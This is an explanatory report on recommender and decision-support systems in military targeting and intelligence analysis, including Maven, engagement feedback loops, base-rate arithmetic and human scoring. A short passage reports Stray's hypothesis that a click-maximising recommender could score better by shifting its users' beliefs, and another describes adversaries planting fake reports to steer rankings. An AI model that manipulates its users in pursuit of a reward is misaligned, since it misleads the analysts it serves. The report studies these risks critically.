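# Recommender systems in defence and intelligence: reliability and accountability

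## What a recommender system does in defence and intelligence work

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items for a user without a separate request for each one. Online shops use recommenders to suggest products, and networking sites use them to suggest colleagues. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use similar software to rank reports for analysts, sort warnings of computer attacks, suggest possible targets, pair weapons with targets and propose plans. A person formally makes each decision, but the software has already influenced which options that person considers.

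Military writers use the term "AI decision support system" (AI-DSS) more often than "recommender system". It means software that gathers data and produces analyses, predictions or suggestions for a human decision-maker. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-DSS platform. Palantir builds it, and it grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to use computer vision to search drone video.

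### The Lincoln Laboratory definition

*Recommender Systems for the Department of Defense and Intelligence Community* (Gadepally, Hancock and colleagues, 2016) is a detailed attempt to apply the commercial idea to government work. It comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works mainly for the US Defense Department, and breaks a recommender into users, objects, ratings and a model. Users are the people whose behaviour the system records or who receive its suggestions. Objects are the things it can suggest, such as products, documents or courses of action (military plans that set out which forces do what, and when). A rating measures how useful one object was to one user. It can be explicit, such as a score out of five, or the system can infer it from engagement signals such as clicks, downloads or time spent on a page. The model uses the existing ratings to estimate the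 missing ones.

A recommender system runs in a cycle. It collects ratings, along with facts about the users, the objects and the situation. It picks out the features that matter (in a network log, the time of an event might be one), turns clicks into numbers and discards variables that add little. Then it estimates how the current user would rate each object they have not yet seen. The operator can then add rules, so that a shop may favour products with a large profit margin, or an agency may favour items that serve a particular objective. The system shows the top result, a list, or everything above some threshold, then records what the user does next and begins again. This can create a feedback loop, because suggestions change users' behaviour and the system is then trained on that behaviour.

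A search engine works by "pull", returning results only when the user types a query, while a recommender works by "push", offering items without one. The difference matters most when an analyst does not know that a relevant report exists and so has no reason to search for it. Gadepally and colleagues stress that filtering in this sense means ranking items, not deleting them. However, although a report ranked four-hundredth is still in the database, an analyst with a deadline will not reach it.

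By the paper's strict test, a system is not a recommender system if its suggestions take no account of past user behaviour. Most targeting tools fail this test. A model that draws boxes around vehicles in drone video learned from labelled pictures, and a tool that ranks aircraft for a strike compares factors such as fuel and flight time. Neither uses officers' past choices. The laboratory's own list of related programs includes one that also fails the test. Structured Knowledge Space, a tool for exploring intelligence reports, supplied information only when users requested it, and Gadepally and colleagues mention recommendations only as something a later version might add.

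Any account of military practice therefore needs to define a recommender system more broadly, as software that puts forward information, targets or actions for a person to accept or reject, whether or not it learns from its users. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report that Arthur Holland Michel prepared for the International Committee of the Red Cross, similarly defines decision support systems as computerised tools that present relevant information or propose options, and it counts the recommendation engines of online shops as one type.

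A drawback of the broad sense is that it groups together software that fails in different ways. A recommender in the strict sense can pick up its users' habits, including bad ones. A vehicle detector doesn't learn from its users in this way, but it can fail when the scenes it is used on differ from those it was trained on. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, give the classic case of an image classifier that was trained on European or winter scenes and then has to find tanks in a desert.

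### Five analysts and six documents

Gadepally and colleagues give a small example of collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes. Five analysts search online documents for signs of cyber attacks and rate each one they read from 1 (useless) to 5 (very useful). Analyst 1 has not read document 5 or 6, and the system has to choose which to show her next.

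| | Doc 1 | Doc 2 | Doc 3 | Doc 4 | Doc 5 | Doc 6 | Similarity to Analyst 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | ? | ? | – |
| Analyst 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Analyst 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.00 |
| Analyst 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Analyst 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −0.79 |

The last column holds the "adjusted cosine similarity" over the four documents that everyone has rated. The calculation subtracts each analyst's average from their ratings, multiplies the two analysts' results document by document, adds up the products, and divides the total by the lengths of both lists (a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares). Analyst 1 averages 4, which leaves 1, −1, 0, 0. Analyst 2 averages 2.25, which leaves 0.75, −1.25, −0.25, 0.75. The products add up to 2 and the lengths are √2 and √2.75, so the similarity is 2 /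 √5.5, or 0.85.

The subtraction corrects for some people marking more harshly than others. It makes a large difference here, because on the plain cosine measure all four colleagues look similar to Analyst 1. Even Analyst 5 scores 0.80, despite giving the lowest possible mark to the document Analyst 1 liked best.

The system now keeps only the colleagues with a similarity of at least 0.5, Analysts 2 and 4. It starts from Analyst 1's average and adds the weighted average of how far each colleague's rating of the new document is above or below that colleague's own average. Those averages, now calculated over all six documents, are 2.17 for Analyst 2 and 3.33 for Analyst 4. Their ratings of Doc 5 are 0.83 and 0.67 above their averages, and their ratings of Doc 6 are 1.17 and 1.33 below. The two weights add up to 1.56.

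Doc 5: 4 + (0.85 × 0.83 + 0.71 × 0.67) / 1.56 ≈ 4.76

Doc 6: 4 − (0.85 × 1.17 + 0.71 × 1.33) / 1.56 ≈ 2.76

The paper gives predictions of 4.75 for Doc 5 and 2.97 for Doc 6. The first is off only by rounding, but the second is an error, because both neighbours rated Doc 5 exactly two points above Doc 6, so the predictions must also differ by exactly two points. The paper also uses four-document averages for the similarities but six-document averages for the predictions. Using four-document averages throughout would give about 4.64 and 2.64. Doc 5 is still the recommendation after these corrections.

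Analyst 3 gave Doc 6 a 5, the highest mark it received, but this rating has no effect on the result. Analyst 1 rated documents 1 and 2 differently and documents 3 and 4 the same, while Analyst 3 did the reverse, so their similarity is exactly zero. Lowering the threshold would not help, since a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum. Ignoring the rating may be right if Analyst 3 simply works on other problems, but Analyst 3 may also have noticed something in Doc 6 that two like-minded colleagues missed. The formula cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only the ratings, which would be the same in both.

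Collaborative filtering also cannot score a document that nobody has read, which matters in intelligence work because the newest report is often the urgent one. A content-based recommender avoids this problem by comparing the documents themselves. Gadepally and colleagues describe one method, non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of documents and words, A, as the product of two smaller tables, W × H, with no negative entries. The inner dimension of the two tables is the number of topics. A user who highlights one item then receives others on the same topic. Shared vocabulary is easy to compute, but it is a rather loose guide to relevance. When the Lincoln group applied the method to Twitter posts and asked for five topics, it got one about dating, one about an acoustic guitar competition in Atlanta, and three that were just Turkish, Spanish and English words.

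### What the software recommends

Ranking reports is the use closest to commercial recommendation. Lincoln Laboratory's Delve suggested documents to analysts with broad, complex questions. It combined both techniques, using the features of each document and the paths people took when browsing. Gadepally and colleagues report that, given one document an analyst had chosen, Delve was significantly better at finding others of interest than methods that used only page attributes or word frequencies.

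In cyber defence the difficulty is the number of alarms. Security software at the retailer Target reported the breach of the company's systems, but staff ignored the report along with many false alarms. A recommender can rank alerts by importance, or weigh the severity of a flaw against the disruption that a repair would cause. The laboratory's CHARIOT program addressed an earlier stage of this work, searching online forums for discussion of attack methods and tools. Its classifier started with a stream in which 1% of posts concerned cyber matters (the base rate, or share of all cases that are of the kind sought) and produced one in which 78% did (the precision, or share of suggested items that are correct). A simple keyword filter achieved a precision of 43%. The base rate and precision don't show how many relevant posts the classifier discarded.

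Target nomination means putting a person, object or place forward as a possible target, before review and approval. Software can do this by looking for signatures that match a known type of target, or by flagging activity that departs from a normal baseline. It can also analyse networks of people. In an example from the ICRC report, phone records show that one suspected combatant receives far more calls than the others, which may be evidence of a leading role, although people also get a lot of calls for other reasons. Maven supports nomination for US forces. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also name Israel's Gospel and Lavender and Ukraine's Delta among systems that process intelligence to support military decisions, usually about targets.

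Matching weapons to targets is partly a well-defined mathematical problem of how to assign a limited stock of weapons to several targets with the best chance of destroying them all at the least expense. Maven includes a recommender for this, which ranks the available units for a given strike. In planning air operations, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software is ideally suited to spreading aircraft and weapons across a day's missions, which resembles scheduling parcel deliveries. But they would have experienced people choose the right weapon for a particular target and plan the mission in detail, because they doubt that an AI-DSS can do this reliably.

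Software that proposes courses of action has the broadest task. A course of action may cover anything from one vehicle's approach to a position to the opening hours of an invasion, and even a routine one can involve hundreds of steps. The ICRC report cites the US Army's Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, which controls artillery fire, as an example of software that proposes such plans, and the Army's Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool as a widely used aid for comparing them. Developers are now trying to speed up this planning with software agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports on one such tool and on continuing concerns about how to govern it.

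### From sensor to approval

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated Maven at a Palantir conference by following a single target through the system. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* transcribes the talk and summarises the screens. A demonstration at a vendor's event is good evidence of how the steps connect, but not of how well each one works.

Maven first combines drone video, satellite imagery, intelligence reports, maps and other feeds, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called the system "essentially an overlay" (Al-Monitor, 2026). Computer vision then marks vehicles in the video. This step is the first to narrow the officer's choices, and its narrowing is the hardest to notice, because the officer cannot click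 on an object that the model fails to mark. The officer could still spot the object in the raw footage, but the purpose of Project Maven was to spare people from staring at raw footage for sixteen hours a day.

The next step is nomination, which turns a detection into an entry on a target board. In the demonstration this took three mouse clicks. The board's columns run from "deliberate" (planned in advance) and "dynamic" (under time pressure) to "in execution" and "complete". A person makes the nomination, but the later steps concern how and when to strike, so the identification of the object is treated as settled unless somebody reopens it.

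The software then generates courses of action, at this stage by ranking the units that could carry out the strike. The criteria on screen were weapon match, time to target, fuel and munitions, and users can adjust them. The top match in the demonstration was four minutes and 23 seconds from the target. Whoever sets the criteria therefore decides much of the ranking before any target appears. In the version shown on stage, every option was also a way of striking. Watching the object for another hour has no flight time or munition match, so it cannot come top of such a list, and a commander who wants that option has to think of it unprompted.

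A person's approval is the last step before Maven automatically passes the target data and fire orders to the artillery units, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report. According to the ICRC report, when one system merges steps that used to involve separate human judgements, the person at the end may only be able to accept or reject a finished plan. He or she then has to judge the sensor data, the identification, the plan and the choice of weapon all at once, and in practice may be deciding only whether to trust the system. If separate systems are linked, so that one identifies a threat, a second plans the response and a third picks the weapon, an error in the first can carry through to the other two, with fewer people in between to stop it.

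Commanders did not see everything before these systems were introduced, either. Stanley recalled operators moving detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that air planners have kept their target lists in spreadsheets and slides, and that the copies at different headquarters stop matching. If a planner moves a target to the no-strike list, it can still be listed as a target in someone else's outdated copy, and civilians or friendly troops can die as a result. A shared database is fairly good at preventing that error. But in the older process, more people handled each case on its way up, and any of them might have raised a doubt.

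### How many people use Maven

Maven has spread quickly. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations. In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, put the number of active users at 20,000, and by early 2026 every combatant command had licences. On 22 September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

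The number will probably keep rising. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level from 1 October 2026. Its previous licence covered only certain commands, on a single secret network. The Pentagon had already raised the ceiling on its Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

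The Maven users counted in these totals do not necessarily deal with targets. According to Terrill, the Marine Corps now files its routine situation reports through a Maven application, and some 5,500 people there used the system in the month before an August 2026 training summit. Mazol's 100,000 may well include many people who use Maven only for such routine work. Maven is also not the Pentagon's most widely used AI tool. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported in September 2026 that GenAI.mil, the department's platform for generative AI, had more than two million users in a single week.

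## How recommendations can distort what analysts read and what agencies collect

A recommender that learns from clicks treats them as evidence of value, although people also click on things that turn out to be useless. Jonathan Stray (2023) argues in *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* that in an intelligence agency this error could reinforce itself until it affects what analysts read, what they believe and what the agency collects next.

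Stray, a researcher at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, gave this warning with a project of the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences in mind. The laboratory is a collaboration between the National Security Agency (NSA) and North Carolina State University, as NC State's *AI Research for National Security* explains. It had set researchers the "grand challenge" of automating a tailored daily report, or TLDR, which would give each intelligence worker a summary of their own subject in the style of the President's Daily Brief. Software would first have to pick a few source reports out of a large pool, often without a query. The laboratory helped to fund Stray's paper.

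Whether a report is relevant depends on the analyst's purpose and situation, which recommendation software cannot observe, so it relies on engagement signals such as clicks. Stray acknowledges that these signals are useful, since people tend to give more attention to what they value. But an inviting title also attracts clicks, even in a database with no tabloid-style clickbait.

With collaborative filtering, one analyst's clicks affect what colleagues see. People click more on items near the top of a list, even when lower items are just as relevant, which is called position bias. If the software counts those clicks in an item's favour, it will put the item near the top for other people too. Popularity bias is the related tendency to show everyone whatever most people click, which may suit the majority but fail an analyst who works on something unusual.

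### Two equally good reports

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose reports A and B are equally useful, and 200 analysts open the tool one after another and see both titles. On average, 60% open whichever report is on top, 20% the one below it, and 20% neither. The tool puts the report with more openings on top and chooses at random when they are tied.

If the tool ranked the two reports at random for each analyst, each report would get about 80 openings. When it ranks them by number of openings, a report that takes an early lead and keeps it gets about 120, and the other about 40.

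The first few analysts largely determine which report later readers see on top, because a trailing report rarely catches up. At each visit, the analyst opens the leading report with probability 0.6 and the trailing one with probability 0.2. The chance that a report *k* openings behind will ever draw level is therefore (0.2/0.6)^*k*, or (1/3)^*k*. That is one in three for a report one opening behind and one in 243 for a report five behind.

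The gap grows further if the tool also learns which subjects are popular. Suppose A and B are now two equally important subjects, and a daily list has 20 places. The tool starts with ten places for each but puts the reports on A at the top, so each of them is opened three times as often as each report on B. It then divides the next list in proportion to the openings, which gives A 15 places and B five.

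| List | Places for subject A | Places for subject B | Share of openings going to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 75% |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 90% |
| 3 | 18 | 2 | 96% |

The ratio of A's openings to B's triples with every list (3 to 1, 9 to 1, 27 to 1), even though no analyst in the example has changed their mind about anything. A real tool would probably have a weaker position effect, but any constant advantage would still compound, only more slowly.

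Engineers can correct for position by dividing each report's openings by the rate at which people open reports in that place on the list. Reports A and B then correctly receive the same score, since 120/0.6 and 40/0.2 both equal 200. To measure the rates, the tool can shuffle the order for some users. Stray expects such methods, developed for other fields, to be adequate for intelligence work. That seems right for a tool with thousands of readers, but less so for a secret subject with ten. With ten readers, report B would get about two openings, each worth five points after the correction, so a single analyst who skipped it would cut its score from 10 to 5.

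### From reading to collection

Correcting for position doesn't help once the analysts' own interests have shifted. People tend to favour what they have already seen repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. An analyst who has read forty reports on subject A knows its names and open questions, and may find the forty-first more relevant than a first report on subject B. The analyst's click then reflects real interest and the tool predicts it correctly, but the analyst has still lost sight of subject B.

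The paper's title refers to the stronger possibility that a system planning many steps ahead to maximise clicks might score better by changing its users than by serving them. It might, for instance, show articles suggesting that everyone else is following a topic. Stray connects this worry with newer recommenders that use reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error against a reward. The simple filter in the five-analyst example cannot plan ahead, but the rest of the argument does not depend on this possibility.

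Analysts' interests influence what an agency collects, as well as what the analysts themselves read. Blanchard and Taddeo (2023), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*, summarise the usual cycle: decision-makers set priorities, agencies collect material to match, staff process and analyse it and distribute the results, and feedback from decision-makers leads to revised priorities. Analysts also influence collection more directly. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets the rules for analytic work in US agencies. Under its current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts are supposed to identify critical gaps in information and work with collectors to fill them. An analyst who sees eighteen reports on subject A and two on subject B will find it much easier to identify the gaps in A.

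Stray's example of skewed collection comes from Paul Pillar, a former senior CIA analyst who wrote about the intelligence gathered on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. Pillar compares the world to a field of rocks, any of which may hide a threat, and an agency cannot look under them all. Policymakers kept urging the agencies to turn over certain rocks, so the agencies concentrated on those and reported on them heavily. The volume of reporting made what lay under those rocks look like a bigger part of the problem than it was.

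The pressure in Pillar's account was political and involved no recommender. Stray borrows only the mechanism, arguing that anything that influences where people look can have the same result. An analyst who feels pressure from a policymaker can complain to an ombuds, an independent official whom ODNI appoints to hear concerns about bias and politicisation. The software case is harder to deal with because an analyst who has not noticed a list slowly narrowing does not know there is anything to report.

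Collection also determines whether anyone can discover the mistake. Richards Heuer, whose CIA handbook on the psychology of analysis Stray cites, advised analysts to look for evidence that disproves their hypotheses. If they reject a hypothesis too early, they stop looking for evidence that might support it. Engineers can fix a ranking that buried a report, but they can't recover a report that nobody collected. Stray therefore thinks the loop through collection, though slower, may be more consequential. Its strength is unknown. Decision-makers' priorities also steer collection, and the paper gives no estimate of how much influence analysts' reading habits add.

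### How much of this anyone has observed

The claim about shifting beliefs rests mainly on simulation. Researchers program artificial users whose tastes move towards whatever they have seen, and connect them to an artificial recommender. The users then consume an increasingly narrow range of content, or split into groups that see different content. Stray considers the result robust because it appears in many differently built simulations. But he also says these simulations typically assume that tastes follow exposure, so their agreement isn't evidence that the assumption is true of analysts.

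Popularity loops have better support. In experiments with music recommendation, rankings that began at random produced runaway differences in popularity, much as in the example above. Evidence from social media about effects on beliefs is weaker. Stray cites a review of hundreds of studies, which found a correlation between digital media use and political polarisation, but many things besides recommenders affect polarisation. In other studies, researchers paid people to stay off social media for several weeks, and polarisation fell in some settings and rose in others.

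Even findings about commercial recommenders may not apply to a new product. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes building POPROX, a live news recommender for research. The team had unexpected problems with ordinary personalisation features and traced them to gaps in the published research. News is probably the commercial product most similar to intelligence reporting, so an agency that relies on the same research should expect at least as many problems.

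For intelligence work, Stray can point to experiments that found confirmation bias in analysis tasks and to Pillar's account of Iraq, but neither involved a recommender. More recent work doesn't appear to have tested the argument either. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a July 2026 review, found no paper that measured whether AI support makes decisions faster, more accurate or better calibrated (meaning that people's confidence matches how often they are right). For the daily report project, *Preliminary Perspectives on Information Passing in the Intelligence Community* set out to interview analysts about how information flows into and out of their work. Knowing this would help trace how one reader's choice reaches another, but it wouldn't test how a ranking affects readers.

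Researchers could run such a test by giving similar groups of analysts the same pool of reports under different rankings for several weeks, then comparing what each group read, concluded and asked collectors to find. The laboratory has published a report on running experiments with recommender interfaces, *recVisit*, so some of the equipment may already exist. Agencies are unlikely to wait for the results. The NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Agencies may take years to notice a loss of breadth, even though they would see a gain in speed within a week.

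### Planted reports and decoys

An adversary can also start a loop on purpose. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Recommender Systems*, describe two general ways people bias commercial rankings. False users generate fake interactions, and dishonest suppliers provide fake items. An outsider can't normally click on anything in a classified network, so without an insider's help a hostile state would have to rely on fake items.

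Ordinary collection can bring in planted material. A double agent passes on a false report, a front website publishes articles for analysts of open sources to find, or a dummy missile launcher stands where a satellite will photograph it. These deceptions are much older than software, but a recommender amplifies them. When analysts open the planted report, the tool shows similar reports to their colleagues, and the agency may assign more collection to the decoy. This can happen even if the report convinces no one, because an analyst who opens it to refute it leaves the same click as one who believes it. A large volume of plausible material can also push a true report down the list.

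Iraq again provides an example, although no recommender was involved. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) reports that virtually all US information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from one source, codenamed Curveball, who was a fabricator. (IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, funds research for the US intelligence agencies.) Officials discounted or ignored contrary evidence. A tool that counted reports without checking where they came from would have treated Curveball's fabrications as well supported.

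Secrecy makes manipulation hard to notice. On a shopping site, customers can compare their results and researchers can open test accounts. But analysts who work on different secrets are often not allowed to tell each other what they have read. Each might see one odd report on a personal list, and nobody would be able to see that the same thing is happening on fifty lists. Outsiders can't help much because, as Blanchard and Taddeo point out, agencies keep most of their uses of AI secret, so researchers have to work from public information.

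The adversary has a similar problem, though, because a foreign service gets little direct feedback on whether its planted report reached anyone. Someone who manipulates a shopping site, by contrast, can watch a product climb the ranking. An agency could continue to deny adversaries this feedback and still improve its own chances of detecting planted reports by letting a small team compare lists across secret subjects. It could also have the tool count independent sources instead of reports.

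### User controls, diversity rules and contrary evidence

The simplest remedy is to let analysts adjust the ranking. Developers have tried letting users switch between algorithms or change the weight of different features. In the laboratory's related *SummShaper* project, Harrison, Evans and colleagues explored letting analysts tailor summaries that identify their sources. Stray objects to relying on controls because few people use them, which is partly why Netflix moved from star ratings to clicks and viewing time. Stray's more serious objection is that users have to notice a bias before they can correct it, and the loop works by changing what seems normal to them.

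Diversity rules limit how many similar items can appear together, so they would stop subject A from taking 18 of the 20 places even if the user noticed nothing. But the software usually measures similarity by content, which can be a poor guide to whether an analyst would see two reports as offering different views. A diversity rule would keep two reports on Curveball's claims that used different words and described different sites, even though both relied on the same fabricator. It might also drop one of two reports that shared almost all their vocabulary but disagreed about whether the weapons existed.

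Asking for disconfirming evidence is closer to what Heuer advised. In 2023, Stray expected that advances in language processing would soon let analysts ask for such evidence directly, and IARPA was then starting a programme with a similar aim. Its software, REASON, would comment on a draft report as the analyst writes, pointing out further evidence and weak reasoning. IARPA's *REASON* compares the software to a grammar checker and states that the further evidence should include contrary evidence. According to HSToday, the comments would cover both the evidence for a judgement and the logic connecting the two.

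REASON starts from what the analyst has concluded rather than what he or she likes to click, so it could interrupt a narrowing loop before the report goes out. However, it can search only what the agency has collected, so it would do less against the slower loop. IARPA planned nearly four years of development with independent testing, and said at the start that success was not guaranteed. Its public pages describe the programme's aims but do not report results.

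### Scoring against the analytic standards

Stray's preferred remedy is to measure quality regularly without relying on clicks. People would score a sample of what the recommender selects, using criteria the agencies already have. ODNI's nine standards for analytic reports cover description of sources, expression of uncertainty, separation of information from assumptions and judgements, alternative explanations, relevance to the reader, logical argument, consistency with earlier judgements, accuracy, and use of visual material.

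Agencies already score reports in this way. ICD 203 requires each agency to run an evaluation programme, and the National Intelligence University (2024) describes how evaluators grade a sample of each agency's reports on a four-point scale for each standard. Stray calls this the IC Rating Scale. The levels run from poor (0) to excellent (3), except for accuracy, which has its own three levels. Van Gelder (2019) explains that two raters should agree on their scores and a third should then check them, with written comments, before the results go into a database.

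The *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) turns the standards into a checklist for scoring an AI system from 0 to 3. John Borek and Seth Marcotte later used ODNI's scale to compare Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot with human analysts. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models did poorly at describing the quality of sources, expressing uncertainty and separating facts from assumptions. They scored best on relevance, clear argument and analysis of alternatives. Raters can therefore use the scale on machine output, although Borek and Marcotte scored written answers rather than a recommender's selection of reports.

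That distinction complicates Stray's proposal. Human scores would fix the example with two reports, because A and B would score the same and the tool would go back to choosing between them at random. They would not fix the list with 18 reports on subject A if each of those reports is excellent. The fault lies in the list as a whole, so Stray suggests that raters might judge a set of items, or the user's impression over a period. But the agencies' scale was designed for finished analysis, and a raw report from an agent in the field isn't required to weigh alternatives. Even on the accuracy standard, raters grade how clearly the writer commits to a judgement, using the levels "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", so a report can score well and later prove false.

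The other difficulties are that rating reports takes a lot of staff time and produces little data. Suppose an agency recommends 20 reports a day to each of its 2,000 analysts. If three people spend 20 minutes each on scoring a report, ten full-time raters can score 80 reports in an eight-hour day. That is 0.2% of the 40,000 daily recommendations, or one report from each analyst's list every 25 working days. Clicks, by contrast, are collected all day with no extra work. Using one rater per report would triple the number scored, but people who apply these criteria separately often disagree, and an average over three or more is much steadier. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* reports that training can substantially improve agreement between raters.

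To the objection about sparse data, Stray replies with a method that YouTube and Facebook already use for customer surveys. Engineers train a model on the scored sample to predict what score a person would give to any other item. The recommender can then rank every report by a mixture such as

ranking score = *w* × predicted clicks + (1 − *w*) × predicted human score,

where *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much clicks count. An analyst would benefit from the raters' work even if they never looked at his or her list.

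This works well for common subjects but less well for rare ones, because a model has little to learn from when the sample contains two reports on a subject or none. Rare subjects are also the first to lose exposure in a popularity loop. The agency could deliberately have raters score more reports on neglected subjects, but they would then score fewer on others. Ranking by predicted scores also favours reports whose predicted scores are too high, which is one reason raters would have to keep scoring reports after the model is in use.

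Stray answers the objection about cost mostly on principle. He argues that no automated intelligence system is credible without human evaluation of this kind, so an agency should pay for it even if it expects no feedback loop. This argument is persuasive, but it doesn't establish how much evaluation is enough. He leaves that to future research, along with whether ordinary users or a special team should do the scoring.

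He also acknowledges that human feedback could make a system "as unbiased as a careful human analyst, but not better". Raters work in the same agencies as the analysts, read much of the same reporting and may share the same assumptions. In 2002, a rater who assumed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction could have given high marks to a list of reports that all supported that assumption.

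## Why accuracy is hard to measure in military and intelligence use

A shop can recommend a kettle and find out within days whether the customer bought it, but a rater who shared the common belief about Iraq's weapons in 2002 had no confirmed answer to check that belief against. Gadepally and colleagues list the differences between commercial and defence use in a table, and most of those differences undermine a test that commercial engineers take for granted.

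### Commercial tests that don't carry over

The most basic difference between commercial and defence recommender systems is in their ground truth, the correct answers used to score suggestions. In commerce, success is usually a concrete action such as a sale or a click. In defence, success means that an action made the mission more likely to succeed, and judging this requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the action. Often the only answers an agency can score suggestions against are its own earlier judgements.

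Even specialists' labels can be wrong. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (2026) examined 62 recordings of network traffic, all labelled as containing Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool that hackers also use to control computers they have broken into. Twenty held no encrypted connection to any address on the list of known attackers. Thirteen destinations labelled benign, which accounted for 11.2% of all connections, were also doubtful because they were in the same small block of addresses as a known attacker's. If any of them was in fact hostile, a detector that flagged it would be wrongly scored as raising a false alarm.

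The consequences of an error also limit how engineers can test a model. A commercial team normally shows a new model to a random half of its customers and compares the two halves (an A/B test), since a bad suggestion only loses the firm a sale. Commanders would not let an unproven model nominate a random half of the targets. A firm can also compare different kinds of error by how much money they lose. Gadepally and colleagues point out that defence has no established equivalent, so there is no agreed way to weigh ten missed missile launchers against one strike on the wrong house.

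When an A/B test is impossible, engineers usually use a held-out test, in which they train the model on part of the old data and score it on the rest. This estimates how well the model will do on more cases of the same kind. But an enemy who learns that software is finding his vehicles from the air will start to cover them, and the model will become less accurate while its held-out score stays the same. Commercial teams notice such a decline and retrain. Government bodies develop, deploy and re-engineer their software over much longer periods, so they may have to rely on one test score for years.

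Commercial systems learn from millions or billions of users, while a defence system may have only hundreds or thousands. Suppose that 20% of users open the top suggestion, and engineers want to test whether a new model raises this to 22%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 6,500 users in each of the test's two groups. A large website gets that many in minutes. An agency with 1,000 analysts has 500 per group and could reliably detect only a rise to about 27.5% or more. Recording many visits from each analyst adds less information than recording the same number from different analysts, because one person's choices tend to be similar.

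One difference in the table makes accuracy easier to measure in defence. The users are trained experts, and an analyst can explain why a suggestion was useless, which a shopper rarely does.

### The same filter on a rarer subject

A filter's precision can depend heavily on the test material. The laboratory's CHARIOT filter achieved a precision of 78%, against 43% for keywords, on a stream in which 1% of posts were relevant. Both figures would fall if relevant posts were rarer, even if the filters' error rates stayed the same.

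The arithmetic is easiest in odds. For any filter,

odds that a passed post is relevant = odds that an incoming post is relevant × (share of relevant posts passed ÷ share of irrelevant posts passed).

When 1% of incoming posts are relevant, the odds that a post is relevant are 1 to 99. Among the posts CHARIOT lets through, the odds are 78 to 22, or about 3.55, so the ratio in brackets is 3.55 × 99, or 351. This means a relevant post was 351 times as likely to get through as an irrelevant one. For the keyword filter, the ratio is about 75. Only the 1% row below comes from the laboratory. The other rows apply the same two ratios to streams with different shares of relevant posts.

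| Relevant share of incoming posts | Relevant share of CHARIOT's output | Relevant share of keyword filter's output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.5% | 89% |
| 1% | 78% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 3.4% | 0.7% |

When 10% of the posts in a stream are relevant, the keyword filter looks almost as good as CHARIOT. At 0.1%, about three out of four posts that CHARIOT passes are irrelevant, and an analyst may well stop reading them. CHARIOT is the same in both cases, so its precision, the share of passed posts that are relevant, is hard to interpret without the base rate. Even at the same base rate, a filter that catches half as many relevant posts can have the same precision. The ratio of CHARIOT's pass rate for relevant posts to its pass rate for irrelevant ones would be about 351 if the rates were 90% and 0.26%, or 45% and 0.13%.

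Test sets often contain far more positive cases than real traffic does. In *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection*, about 55% of the test cases were malicious. The best method found 92% of these, with a precision (the share of flagged cases that were malicious) of 86%. If it made errors at the same rates on traffic that was 1% malicious, its precision would be roughly 5%. The study also includes a dummy detector that flags everything. It scored 0.71 on F1, which combines precision with the share of malicious cases found, compared with 0.88 for the best method.

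*Packet2Vec* (2020) reports an example from a more imbalanced set of network traffic. At one setting, its classifier found 98.8% of the malicious traffic, but about 94% of what it returned was harmless. The ROC curve, a popular graph, tends to hide this problem because it plots the share of real cases caught against the share of harmless cases flagged, and neither share changes with the base rate.

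### Outcomes that nobody sees

Base-rate calculations assume that someone can eventually tell whether the software was right, but in targeting, the feedback depends on what people did with the suggestion. There is usually no file on a site the software never suggested, and if an officer rejected a suggestion, nobody may ever learn what was there.

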